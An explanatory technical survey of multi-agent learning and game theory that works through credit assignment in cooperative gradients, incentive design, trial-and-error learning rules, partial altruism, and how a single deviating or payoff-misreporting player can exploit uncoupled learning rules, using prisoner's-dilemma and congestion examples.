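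A gradient estimate can have low variance and still rarely show players which way to move. Suppose the group gets a reward only if every player contributes. With 20 players who each contribute half the time, that happens about once in a million rounds. In every other round the raw reward is zero and gives no direction. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) analyses a simple cooperative game with two actions per agent in which the chance of a step in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents. The variance of the estimate also falls, because the estimate is nearly always zero.

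### Separating one player's contribution

Most remedies involve estimating how much of the total is due to each player. One is to reward each player with the actual total minus what the total would be without that player. In the contribution game, this difference is the player's own contribution, so the noise from the others disappears. For a turbine, it is the farm's output with the turbine running minus the output with it switched off. Marden and colleagues note that this reward makes the turbines' problem a potential game in which the profile that maximizes the potential also maximizes the farm's output. But calculating the reward requires the airflow model that engineers lack.

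Another remedy is COMA, a 2018 method that trains a neural network to predict the reward from everyone's actions. It then subtracts the average reward the player would have earned across its own possible actions, with the others' actions held fixed. In the contribution game, this makes every estimate 1, whatever the others do. Kuba and colleagues show that the subtraction reduces noise from the other players but not from the player's own exploration. They derive the baseline (the amount to subtract) that minimizes variance. An approximation of it made training more stable and improved results in StarCraft battles and simulated robot control.

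A third group of methods represents the total value of a joint action as a combination of separate values, one for each agent. The simplest method adds these values, but a sum cannot represent the common-interest game in which the payoff is 3 for matching on A, 1 for matching on B and 0 for a mismatch. Any sum of separate values must give the two matches the same total as the two mismatches, but in this game the totals are 4 and 0.

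In *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Yang and Liu (2026) argue that the noise still grows with the number of agents in all these methods. This seems to conflict with the finding about COMA, but Kuba and colleagues assume the predictions are exact, whereas in practice the network must learn them from the same noisy rewards.

Yang and Liu's own method takes its extra information from an engineering model of the whole system. In a data centre, for example, queueing theory can describe an efficient balance of work across servers, without saying what each scheduler should do to achieve it. Their agents follow

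(1 − α) × (gradient of the shared reward) − α × (gradient of the distance from the model's efficient state).

An agent can compute its part of the second gradient from the few servers it affects, so the noise in that part doesn't grow with the number of agents. The method was tested on cloud scheduling and on power dispatch, where agents decide how much electricity generators should produce. In both tasks, learning converged within ten episodes on average for every group size up to 1,500 agents of different kinds. In large groups, the method outperformed carefully tuned versions of two widely used learning algorithms, as well as centralised rules of thumb.

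They prove that the guidance leaves the fixed points of the original objective unchanged, but the proof assumes that moving towards the model's efficient state always improves the shared reward. An inaccurate model could therefore lead the agents to the wrong outcome. This risk increases with the number of agents, N, because larger groups rely more on the model. The variance of the first gradient is proportional to N, so its weight 1 − α must shrink about as fast as 1/√N to keep the total noise bounded, and a large group mostly follows the model. The method suits power grids and data centres, where good models exist, better than wind farms.

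An agent may also be able to use itself as a model of its partner. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025), two agents learn from a collective reward, with a correction term for how that reward changes with the other agent's policy. The term is meant to make success vary less between runs. Computing it normally requires access to the other agent's policy, but because both agents have the same reward and the same best policy, the paper also tries a version in which each agent uses its own policy instead. This shortcut would be misleading in a game where the players should act differently, such as the prisoner's dilemma with temptation 7.

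### Adjusting the cooperative gradient

Players who can see everyone's payoffs during training can do more than follow the slope of the total. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, proposed a rule called Altruistic Gradient Adjustment, which also takes account of each player's own interest. They state it for losses. For payoffs, the players move in the direction

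∇W + λ(g + b), with b = −H∇W.

Here g lists each player's own slope, H is the Hessian of W, and λ is a weight. The vector b is the direction that most quickly reduces the length of ∇W. Near a peak it points roughly towards the peak, but near the bottom of a valley it points towards the bottom, because the gradient is zero there too. The rule therefore lets λ change sign. Its size is fixed, and its sign is that of

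(∇W·b)(g·b + b·b).

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, if both players cooperate half the time, each has a slope of 2 for the total payoff and −1.5 for their own, and each entry of b is 4. Both factors in the sign rule are positive, so λ is positive. With λ = 1, each player moves at a speed of 2 + (−1.5 + 4) = 4.5, more than twice as fast as under the plain climb.

To apply the rule, players need to compute only the product of the Hessian and the gradient, not the whole Hessian. This takes time proportional to the number of parameters. But players still have to exchange their rewards during training.

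The supporting theorem shows that, with the right sign, the adjustment turns the players' direction towards a nearby peak or away from a nearby valley. It doesn't cover saddles, and with mixed strategies a fixed point away from the boundary can't be a strict peak. The theorem also doesn't show that players come to rest at a peak. In the shared-resource game, for instance, when the players evenly split the best total, X = 1/2, ∇W and b are zero but each player's own slope is 1/4. Just above or below that total, the sign rule turns the selfish term back towards it, but the term doesn't shrink to zero as the players get closer, so with a fixed step size they keep jumping back and forth across the best total.

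The experiments compared the adjusted rule with selfish learning, plain cooperative learning and several other methods. In the simplest experiment, two players each had a budget of 1 and could contribute any part of it to a pot, which grew by half and was split evenly, so the highest possible total was 3. Averaged over 50 runs of at most 100 steps, the total reached 2.90 with the adjusted rule, 2.81 with plain cooperative learning and 2.32 with selfish learning. Every unit contributed raises the total by 0.5, so there is no local maximum below 3 where plain cooperative learning could get stuck. It probably fell short only because the number of steps was limited.

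The larger tests used neural networks. In Cleanup, the game about apples and a polluted river, five agents trained with the adjusted rule reached an average total of 105, about 56% more than the next best method. In Harvest, where picking too many apples slows their regrowth, the adjusted rule beat the next best method by about 34 points, on totals in the hundreds. In both games, the rewards were also slightly more equal than under plain cooperation. Li and colleagues also adapted a StarCraft battle so that each of ten units earned reward for the damage it dealt and lost reward if it was eliminated. The adjusted rule won 92.6% of battles against the built-in opponent, nearly 24 percentage points more than the next best method.

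Each step took 2.7 times as long as a selfish step, but in the pot game the rule needed fewer than half as many steps as plain cooperation. The margins in the larger games may be somewhat inflated. They come from only three runs per method, and the team chose λ = 100 because it did best among four values on the same games.

### Charging for the external effect

A planner can instead leave the players selfish and charge each of them for the harm it causes others. The right charge is based on the harm at the profile where the players end up once charged, which the planner doesn't know in advance. In the shared-resource game with two players, selfish users take 1/3 each, and at that point each extra unit of use by player 1 lowers player 2's payoff by 1/3. If the planner set the charge at 1/3 per unit, each user would cut back to 2/9, and total use would fall to 4/9, below the best total of 1/2.

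*Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* solves this by letting the charges follow the players. After each round the planner sets

new charge = (1 − β) × old charge + β × harm to others at the current profile,

where the harm is the external effect with its sign reversed. A negative charge is a subsidy. Meanwhile the players adjust their strategies with a step size γ, for example by moving part of the way to their best reply. Both step sizes shrink over time, but β must shrink faster, so that β/γ tends to zero. Step sizes proportional to 1/k for the charges and 1/k^0.6 for the strategies, where k counts rounds, would meet the paper's conditions. The players then have time to settle near the equilibrium for the current charges before those charges change much.

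If the charges and strategies both stop moving, each charge equals the harm its player does, and the resulting Nash equilibrium is socially optimal. In the shared-resource game, starting from no charges, both charges rise to 1/4 while each player's use falls from 1/3 to 1/4. Each player then earns 1/8 from the resource but pays 1/16 in charges, so it ends up with less than the 1/9 it earned without them. Refunding the money in amounts that don't depend on a player's own use would leave both players better off than without charges, and wouldn't change their incentives.

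The paper proves that such a fixed point always exists if the social cost is strictly convex (in terms of payoffs, if the planner's objective is strictly concave). To prove that the process reaches it, the paper assumes that players converge to equilibrium under any fixed charges and that one of two further conditions holds.

The first condition is that raising one player's charge increases the harm each other player does, and that large enough charges exceed the harm. Roads meet this condition, with a toll on each road in place of a charge on each player. A higher toll on one road pushes drivers onto the others, where they add to the congestion. The correct toll is the number of drivers on the road multiplied by the delay one more driver causes each of them. In Pigou's example, with half the drivers on the faster road, that toll is worth half an hour. Travel time plus toll then comes to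 an hour on both roads, so drivers have no reason to switch.

The shared-resource game doesn't meet this condition, because a higher charge makes player 2 use less, which leaves less for player 1 to harm. The second condition is more general. It requires a Lyapunov function that keeps falling as the charges adjust. The paper gives one for competing firms whose profits have the same form as the payoffs in the shared-resource game. In that example, the planner also counts an environmental cost of λxᵢ² for each firm. The proof requires λ to exceed the rate at which the price falls with output, but solving the equations for the charges shows that any positive λ is enough as long as all the firms keep producing.

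With λ = 0, the planner's objective is no longer strictly concave, and initial differences between charges persist. If the planner of the shared-resource game starts with charges of 0.2 for player 1 and 0 for player 2, the charges end at 0.35 and 0.15. Total use still reaches 1/2, but player 1 uses 0.15 and player 2 uses 0.35.

The information problem now falls to the planner, who must know the slope of every player's payoff at the current profile. For roads, traffic counts and a formula for congestion may be enough. For wind turbines, the planner would need the missing model of the airflow. The players must also treat their charges as given. In the shared-resource game, each player's charge rises with the other's use, so a player who understood the rule could deliberately use more to raise the other's charge and make the other cut back.

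Players can do without a planner by sharing their measurements. Menon and Baras (2014) study agents that measure only their own payoffs and exchange information with their neighbours in a connected network. Their method builds on extremum seeking, in which a controller varies its setting slightly and infers the slope from how the output responds. They prove that agents that start close enough to a local optimum of total welfare end up as near to it as desired. They intend the method for wind farms, where it needs communication between turbines but no model of the airflow.

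### Content and discontent players

Marden and colleagues' learning rule also requires no communication. Players choose among finitely many actions and observe only their own actions and payoffs, so the rule is completely uncoupled. Payoffs are scaled between 0 and 1. Each player remembers a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and a mood, either content or discontent.

A content player usually repeats its benchmark action, but with a tiny probability ε^c it tries another at random. If its action and payoff both match the benchmark, it stays content. If either has changed, it takes the new action and payoff as its benchmark, then stays content with probability ε^(1−u), where u is the new payoff, and otherwise becomes discontent. A discontent player picks a random action every round and, with the same probability ε^(1−u), becomes content with the result. Since ε is small, players are much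 more likely to accept high payoffs than low ones.

No player ever sees the total, but the total still determines where the group settles. If all n players are discontent, the chance that they all accept a given profile at once is the product of their separate chances:

ε^(1−u₁) × … × ε^(1−uₙ) = ε^(n−W).

Multiplying the players' probabilities of accepting a profile adds their payoffs in the exponent, so they accept a profile more easily when its total payoff is higher. They leave every settled profile at roughly the same rate, because any player's experiment can unsettle everyone. They therefore spend most of their time at the profile with the highest total payoff.

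In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 1/2, mutual defection gives each 1/3, and a lone defector gets 2/3 while the other gets nothing. If two discontent players happen to cooperate, the probability that both accept the result is ε. For each of the other three outcomes, it is ε^(4/3), which is smaller. So the players favour mutual cooperation, even though it isn't a Nash equilibrium.

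A state is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time that players spend in it doesn't vanish as ε tends to zero. Marden and colleagues prove that the stochastically stable states are exactly those in which everyone is content and the profile maximises W. So for a small fixed ε, the players are at such a profile most of the time, but they never settle there permanently.

The theorem requires the game to be interdependent, which means that any group that doesn't include every player can change the payoff of someone outside it. Otherwise discontent can't spread. In the paper's counterexample, player 1 gets 1/2 from action A and 1/4 from action B whatever player 2 does. Player 2 gets 3/4 if both choose B, 1/4 if both choose A and nothing otherwise. The total payoff is highest when both choose B, but player 2 can't affect player 1's payoff, and the profile where both choose A is stochastically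 stable. In *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games*, Taupin, Leturc and Le Martret (2025) make the more general point that if nobody can influence a player who harms the others, a rule without communication can avoid a poor outcome only by making players leave situations that look ideal to them.

### Escaping local peaks, and the wait

This rule isn't a gradient method, because players don't estimate slopes or take small steps. They can therefore jump from one peak to another. In the 3-and-1 game, with all payoffs divided by 4 to fit the scale, gradient climbers who start near the B corner stay there. Players with moods eventually leave it, and they are about 1/ε times as likely to accept matching on A as matching on B, or about 100 times if ε is 0.01.

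A penalty for mismatches weakens this preference because it widens the range of payoffs that must be scaled to fit between 0 and 1. With a penalty of 10, the scaled payoffs for the two matches are about 0.93 and 0.79, and with ε = 0.01 the players accept A only 3.7 times as readily as B. Restoring the factor of 100 would require an ε of one ten-millionth.

A smaller ε makes the players much slower. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, with ε = 0.001 and c = 2, the value used in its worked example, each player experiments about once in a million rounds, and the group keeps each profile it settles on for about 500,000 rounds. It spends only about three quarters of its time at mutual cooperation. An ε of one millionth raises that to about 97%, but players who start content with mutual defection then wait about 500 billion rounds before anything changes. Players who know the slope of W can reach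 mutual cooperation in a few steps.

Larger groups wait longer. The constant c must be at least the number of players, n, because a discontent group may need up to about 1/ε^n rounds to agree on a profile, and its agreements must last longer than that. With ten players and ε = 0.1, each player would experiment at most once in ten billion rounds. *Multiagent Learning in Large Anonymous Games* (2009) gives a similar estimate, of order 1/ε^n, for rules that rely on a sequence of experiments to lead players to an equilibrium.

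Random changes in payoffs are also a problem, because a content player reacts to any change in its payoff. A turbine in gusty wind would hardly ever stay content. Marden and colleagues avoid this by assuming that wind conditions are fixed. In a related rule by Taupin and colleagues, players repeat each action for many rounds, average the payoffs and round the result, so that small fluctuations no longer count as changes. Players who already have the highest possible payoff don't experiment. If some profile gives everyone that payoff, the players reach such a profile with probability 1 and stay there.

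When no such profile exists, their rule favours the Nash equilibrium with the highest total, provided an equilibrium exists in which nobody randomises. It uses two extra moods, hopeful and watchful, in which a player waits another round before reacting to a change. In the prisoner's dilemma, this rule would lead players to mutual defection, because that is the only equilibrium. The rule with two moods leads them to mutual cooperation, but only if both players follow it. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* shows that a single player who behaves differently can move the group far from the highest total.

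## What happens when some players are selfish or only partly cooperative?

When both players in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 use gradient ascent to maximize total welfare W, they reach mutual cooperation and get 3 each. The outcome changes if player 1 maximizes W while player 2 maximizes only its own payoff. If p and q are their probabilities of cooperating, player 1's slope is 3 − 2q, which is always positive, and player 2's slope is −1 − p, which is always negative. If both start at one half and add 0.1 times their slope at every step, they reach p = 1 and q = 0 in three steps. Player 1 then gets 0 and player 2 gets 5.

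Player 1 would have done better by being selfish too, since mutual defection gives each player 1. But the total payoff is 5 instead of 2, and the outcome is Pareto-optimal because any change that helped player 1 would hurt player 2.

The split is even more unequal in the shared-resource game. The cooperative player stops adjusting only when total use X is 1/2, however the two divide it, while the selfish player keeps taking more until its own use equals 1 − X. Both stop when the selfish player uses 1/2 and the cooperative player uses nothing. The total payoff is then 1/4, the highest possible, but the cooperator gets none of it. Two selfish players would get 1/9 each. With two selfish players and one cooperator, the cooperator still ends up using nothing and the selfish players use 1/3 each, so the total payoff is only 2/9.

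### Players who care partly about the group

Players can also fall between the two extremes. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma give a weight w to the average payoff and 1 − w to their own. Player 1 then follows the slope of (1 − w)u₁ + w(u₁ + u₂)/2, which is

(1 − w)(−1 − q) + w(3 − 2q)/2 = 2.5w − 1 − q.

Player 1 therefore cooperates more when q is below 2.5w − 1 and less when q is above it. Player 2 reacts to p in the same way.

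| Altruism weight w | Stable outcome | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Both defect | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Between 0.4 and 0.8 | One cooperates, the other defects | 0 and 5 | 5 |
| Above 0.8 | Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 6 |

In the middle range, a player wants to cooperate if the other defects and to defect if the other cooperates. At w = 0.6, for example, both slopes are zero at p = q = 1/2, but any gap between p and q grows like e^t. If player 1 starts at p = 0.51 and player 2 at q = 0.49, player 1 ends up always cooperating and gets 0, although both care equally about the group.

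### When more altruism raises the total

The total in the table never falls as w rises, but in other games it can fall at some equilibria. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (Milchtaich, 2012) shows this for symmetric games in which all players become more altruistic to the same degree.

Whether more altruism raises the total payoff depends on a form of stability that doesn't involve any learning process. Suppose everyone uses strategy y, and the players switch one after another to a nearby strategy x. Strategy y is stable if, for every nearby x, the switches lower the switchers' payoffs on average, counting the altruistic part. It is definitely unstable if the switches raise those payoffs on average. Milchtaich proves that when the equilibrium strategy changes continuously with the altruism weight, increasing the weight raises the total payoff if the equilibria along the way are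 stable and lowers it if they are definitely unstable.

For two players who each choose a single number, Milchtaich also gives a formula for an equilibrium away from the boundaries. In terms of w, it is

dW/dw = −4(1 − w) · μ · (dy/dw)²,

where μ is the eigenvalue for a small disturbance that moves both players in the same direction. A negative μ means that such a disturbance dies out, and W then rises with w.

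In the shared-resource game, μ is −(3 − w). As w rises from 0 to 1, each player's use falls from 1/3 to 1/4 and the total payoff rises from 0.222 to 0.25. At w = 0.5 the total payoff is 0.24, so players who give half their weight to the group get almost two thirds of the possible gain.

The earlier stag hunt, in which A always gives 0 and B gives a positive payoff only if both players choose it, has an unstable mixed equilibrium, where μ is 4. As w rises from 0 to 1, the probability of A at that equilibrium rises from 1/4 to 5/8, and the total payoff falls from 0 to −1.125. But gradient players almost never stay there. The mixed equilibrium lies on the boundary between starting points that lead to A and those that lead to the better outcome, B. Altruism shifts that boundary so that more starting points lead to B. The fall in the total payoff at the mixed equilibrium is therefore a poor guide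 to how altruism affects players who learn.

The prisoner's dilemma also shows that an equilibrium can be stable by Milchtaich's definition but unstable under gradient learning. The equilibrium at p = q = 2.5w − 1 has μ = −1, which makes it stable in Milchtaich's sense, and the total payoff there rises smoothly from 2 to 6 as w goes from 0.4 to 0.8. But two separate gradient players move away from it, because a gap between p and q grows. They end up at a corner, where their strategies no longer change with w, so the theorem doesn't apply.

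A simpler argument shows why the total, W, still never falls as w rises. With weight w, both players climb the function (1 − w)P + wW/2, where P is the potential that selfish players climb. The stable outcomes in this game are the highest points of that function. Raising w moves weight from P to W, so the highest point can only move to a profile where W is at least as large. Milchtaich gives a similar intuition for symmetric potential games.

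In games with more actions, stability under a learning rule may not ensure that players earn more when they care more about each other's payoffs. In one of Milchtaich's variants of rock–scissors–paper, the replicator equation leads players to the mixed equilibrium, but the equilibrium payoff falls from 0.069 to 0.038 when each player raises the weight on the other's payoff from 0 to 0.4 times the weight on its own. Milchtaich also notes that a complete theory for asymmetric games is still out of reach.

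### Games of love and hate

Caring about others can have a much stronger effect if it is the only way players influence one another. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, study games in which a player's payoff depends on its own action and the other players' payoffs, but not directly on the others' actions. Under further conditions, they prove that every Nash equilibrium is Pareto-optimal, whether the players love one another, hate one another or feel a mixture of the two.

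A simple example shows why. Let aᵢ be what player i's own action is worth to it, and let k be how much it cares about the other's payoff:

u₁ = a₁ + k·u₂ and u₂ = a₂ + k·u₁.

Solving the two equations gives

u₁ = (a₁ + k·a₂)/(1 − k²),

and likewise for player 2. If k is between −1 and 1, each player does best by making its own aᵢ as large as possible, and the total, (a₁ + a₂)/(1 − k), is highest when both do so. The same holds for k = 1/2, where they wish each other well, and for k = −1/2, where they resent each other.

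The reason is that player 1's action affects player 2's payoff only through player 1's own payoff. A selfish player 1 stops at the peak of that payoff, where a small move barely changes it and so barely changes player 2's payoff either. The external effect is therefore zero at that point. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, by contrast, a player who defects hurts the other directly and gains from doing so.

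The other important condition is coherence. For any actions, the equations for the payoffs must have exactly one solution, and the players' reactions to each other's payoffs must not grow without limit. The same must hold when some players' payoffs are fixed. Each player's payoff must also change continuously with the payoffs of the others.

Coherence excludes the prisoner's dilemma. Ray and Vohra's 2018 working paper of the same title discusses a version where mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 2 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 1. These payoffs solve the equations above with k = −2 if cooperating sets aᵢ to 9 and defecting sets it to 6. But if player 2's payoff fell by 1, player 1's would rise by 2, player 2's would then fall by another 4, and so on without limit. Ray and Vohra can stop this spiral by capping the reactions, but then the payoffs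 jump instead of changing continuously.

Their argument works for any prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 came from a coherent game. Mutual defection pays each player 1, and neither gains by switching to cooperation. Ray and Vohra prove that in a coherent game, a player would also gain nothing by switching if the other's payoff stayed at 1. So a cooperator gets at most 1 when its partner gets 1. Coherence also implies that a cooperator gets more than its partner when the partner's payoff is extremely low. By continuity, there is some e, no higher than 1, such that a cooperator gets e when its partner gets e. Both players getting e is then a solution for mutual cooperation, and since there is only one solution, mutual cooperation would have to pay e instead of 3.

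Milchtaich's players can also care about each other's payoffs, but those payoffs still depend directly on everyone's actions, so an equilibrium can be inefficient. Few economic situations satisfy Ray and Vohra's conditions, and Ray and Vohra don't claim that many do. One of their examples is an economy in which each firm's profit raises national income and therefore demand for other firms' goods.

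Their limit on reactions is stricter than necessary in some cases. *Affective interdependence and welfare* (2023) lets the two players in a separable game like the one above care about each other to different degrees. It finds that the equilibrium is still Pareto-optimal when one player's coefficient is larger than 1, provided that the product of the two coefficients has an absolute value below 1. For the prisoner's dilemma with k = −2, the product is 4, so the condition fails.

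### Groups with some altruists

In a large group, cooperators can do well despite the selfish players, because they also meet one another. Suppose players meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. A share s of them are altruists, who use gradient ascent on the average payoff, and the rest are selfish. The altruists all cooperate and earn 3s on average, while the selfish players defect and earn 1 + 4s. The altruists always earn less than the selfish players, but once they make up more than a third of the population, they earn more than they would if everyone defected.

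Altruists can also make the group worse off. Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024), in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, prove that in symmetric games with two actions, this is possible only if welfare is a convex function of the share of players who cooperate. In one of their examples, mutual cooperation pays 21, mutual defection pays 20, and a lone defector gets 22 while the other gets 1. If a share z of the population cooperates, the average payoff is

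20 − 17z + 18z².

It falls until z reaches about 0.47, because cooperators mostly meet defectors, and then rises to 21 at full cooperation.

If altruists make up less than 47% of the population, any cooperation by them lowers the average payoff, so they defect and do no harm. A larger group of altruists can be in equilibrium at the lowest point, where the average is 16, or 20% less than if everyone were selfish. Hill and colleagues use this worst equilibrium to measure the harm. It is unstable when altruists adjust their behavior to raise the average, since a small change in either direction raises it, but the average can still stay below its level when everyone is selfish. For example, if altruists make up 60% of the population and more than 47% of all players cooperate at the start, all the altruists end up cooperating. The average is then 16.3, and it would fall if they cooperated slightly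 less. Full cooperation by the altruists gives a higher average than universal defection only if they make up more than 94% of the population.

The evidence from traffic is similarly mixed. If a quarter of the drivers in Pigou's two-road example are altruists, they choose the road that always takes an hour, which is no longer than they would spend if everyone were selfish. The others then need only 45 minutes. For games in which each player chooses one resource whose delay grows linearly with use, *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) proves that with a share α of altruists, the total delay in the worst equilibrium is at most (4 − 2α)/(3 − α) times the lowest possible. This limit falls from 4/3 with no altruists to 1.2 when half the players are altruists, and to 1 when all are.

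On more complex road networks, *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) finds that adding altruists can increase congestion. The worst-case harm is greatest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic and vanishes as that share approaches zero or one. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) gives conditions that rule out this harm on networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side. Every driver must be able to use every route, and no part of the network may resemble Braess's paradox, in which an extra road slows everyone down.

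### Adjusting altruism to avoid exploitation

A player who doesn't know whether the others will cooperate could start out generous and become more selfish if it falls behind. SA-IGA, short for socially-aware infinitesimal gradient ascent, works this way. Each player i has its own altruism weight wᵢ and makes two adjustments at each step:

- It moves its strategy along the slope of (1 − wᵢ)uᵢ + wᵢ × (the average payoff).
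- It adds to wᵢ a small multiple of uᵢ − (the average payoff), while keeping wᵢ between 0 and 1.

A player who earns more than the average therefore becomes more altruistic, and one who earns less becomes more selfish. An earlier version by Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Socially-Aware Multiagent Learning*, changes the weight in the same direction but by a fixed amount each time.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, the rule for player 1 becomes

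dp/dt = 2.5w₁ − 1 − q and dw₁/dt = 2.5ε(q − p),

where ε is how fast weights change relative to strategies. Whoever cooperates more loses altruism. The outcome in which one player gets 0 and the other 5 therefore can't last, because the cooperator's weight keeps falling until it starts to defect. Zhang and colleagues prove that mutual defection is stable when both weights are below 0.4 and mutual cooperation when both are above 0.8. No other resting point is stable.

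Zhang and colleagues also tested a practical version that needs only the player's own payoff and the average payoff in each round. With both weights starting at 0.85, players converged to mutual cooperation from all 20 random starting strategies. They conclude that sufficiently altruistic players always do so, but the theorem covers only starts close to mutual cooperation. If one player begins by cooperating much more than the other, its weight may fall below 0.8 on the way.

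In 100 random games with two actions per player, in which each player ranked the four outcomes from 1 to 4, the players earned an average total of 7.24. With two earlier learning rules, one of which was also designed to reach mutual cooperation, the average totals were 6.50 and 6.54.

Against a selfish opponent in the prisoner's dilemma, an altruistic player who started with weight w = 1 ended up defecting. The selfish player cooperated less and less, so the altruistic player's payoff fell below the average and its weight dropped. In another game, the altruistic player stayed altruistic. When it chose its first action and the selfish player chose their second, each got 4, which gave the highest combined payoff. Because they earned the same amount, the weight did not change. At the game's only Nash equilibrium, they would have got 3.67 and 2.5.

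The rule protects players from earning less than others, which is not always in their interest. Zhang and colleagues ran a game in which each of three players could contribute 2 to a pot, which was doubled and split equally. Three SA-IGA players all learned to contribute and gained 2 each. When one player was selfish, the other two eventually stopped contributing, and nobody gained anything. If the two had kept contributing, they would have gained 0.67 each and the selfish player 2.67.

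### What one deviant can do

SA-IGA players notice exploitation by comparing their own payoff with the average. Players who see only their own payoff can't do this. In *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, Vade Shah and Jason Marden examine what happens to such players when one of them deviates. They begin with Marden, Young and Pao's rule for content and discontent players, which keeps the group at the highest total payoff most of the time if everyone follows it.

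The main example is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 0.5, mutual defection gives each 0.2, and a lone defector gets 0.8 while the other player gets 0. The table shows the long-run outcome when player 2 follows the rule and player 1 does something else.

| Player 1's behaviour | Long-run outcome | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the same rule | Both cooperate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
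| Always cooperates | Player 2 defects | 0 | 0.8 |
| Always defects | Both defect | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chooses at random | All four outcomes equally often | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Deviates strategically | Player 1 defects alone | 0.8 | 0 |

A random player keeps changing the others' payoffs, so they never stay content for long. If player 1 is instead stubborn and always cooperates, player 2 can no longer affect what player 1 does, and player 1's discontent no longer disturbs player 2. Player 2 then chooses between payoffs of 0.5 and 0.8 for itself, so the rule that was supposed to maximise the total payoff leads it to exploit player 1.

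Shah and Marden prove that every completely uncoupled rule has this weakness in some game. Their proof for a stubborn deviant uses a three-player game in which player 3 always chooses B. Player 1 then gets 0 from A and 0.1 from B, whatever player 2 does. The total payoff is highest only when player 1 chooses A and player 2 chooses B, because player 2 then gets 0.9. If that 0.9 is changed to 0, the total is highest only when player 1 chooses B. Player 1 sees the same payoffs in both games, so no rule based on those payoffs can make the right choice in both.

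### Deviating for profit

A strategic deviant can keep the original rule and change only how picky it is. In Shah and Marden's version, a player accepts a payoff u with probability ε^(b(1−u)), where ε is small and b is between 0 and 1. A larger b makes the player less willing to accept a low payoff. If everyone else uses b and the deviant uses b′, the group favours the profile that maximises

(the sum of the others' payoffs) + (b′/b) × (the deviant's payoff).

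Suppose player 2 uses b = 1/2 and player 1 uses b′ = 1, so player 1's payoff counts double. The weighted sum is then 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5 for mutual cooperation and 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 when player 1 defects alone, so the players settle on the second outcome. This outcome is still Pareto-optimal, because any maximum of a sum with positive weights is, but the total payoff falls from 1 to 0.8.

This trick fails if the others already use b = 1, since b can't be any larger. The deviant can then switch to a rule of never experimenting while content but readily becoming discontent when it gets less than its highest possible payoff. Its random actions while discontent unsettle the other players, and the whole group keeps searching until the deviant gets that payoff. Shah and Marden prove that this works in every interdependent game, the class in which the original rule guarantees the best total.

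There is a proof that no completely uncoupled rule can both lead players to the best total in every interdependent game and leave no one with a reason to deviate. In the proof, player 1 follows the same rule as everyone else but feeds it false payoffs, replacing 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 with 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.9. The order stays the same, but every payoff except the highest is now close to zero.

The rule uses only the payoffs it receives, so the players behave as they would if the false payoffs were real. Under those payoffs, the total is 0.52 for mutual cooperation, 0.21 for mutual defection, 0.8 if player 2 defects alone, and 0.9 if player 1 defects alone. A rule that always finds the highest total will therefore lead player 1 to defect alone, which gives player 1 a real payoff of 0.8 instead of 0.5.

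If both players distorted their payoffs in this way under the rule with content and discontent players, the two outcomes with a lone defector would tie for the highest total. By symmetry, each player would be the lone defector half the time and average 0.4, less than the 0.5 from honest play. The choice between honest and distorted payoffs is then itself a prisoner's dilemma, because distorting earns a player 0.8 instead of 0.5 if the other is honest, and 0.4 instead of 0 if the other distorts.

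Shah and Marden suggest that rules with communication or coordination might be more robust, especially if they let players detect a deviant and don't depend on everyone being able to disturb everyone else. They don't construct such a rule or prove that one exists. Communication alone wouldn't remove the problem if players could lie about their payoffs. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 climb the sum of their reported payoffs, and player 2 reports double its true payoff. If p and q are the probabilities that players 1 and 2 cooperate, the slopes of the reported total are 7 − 3q for player 1 and 2 − 3p for player 2, so player 1 ends up cooperating and player 2 defecting. Player 2 gets 5 instead of the 3 it would get by being honest.

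The theorem on profitable deviation shows only that a player can gain by deviating in at least one game, so there may still be kinds of games in which no player can. In a common-interest game, for example, the outcome with the highest total payoff also gives every player its highest possible payoff, so no player can gain by deviating from the rule.
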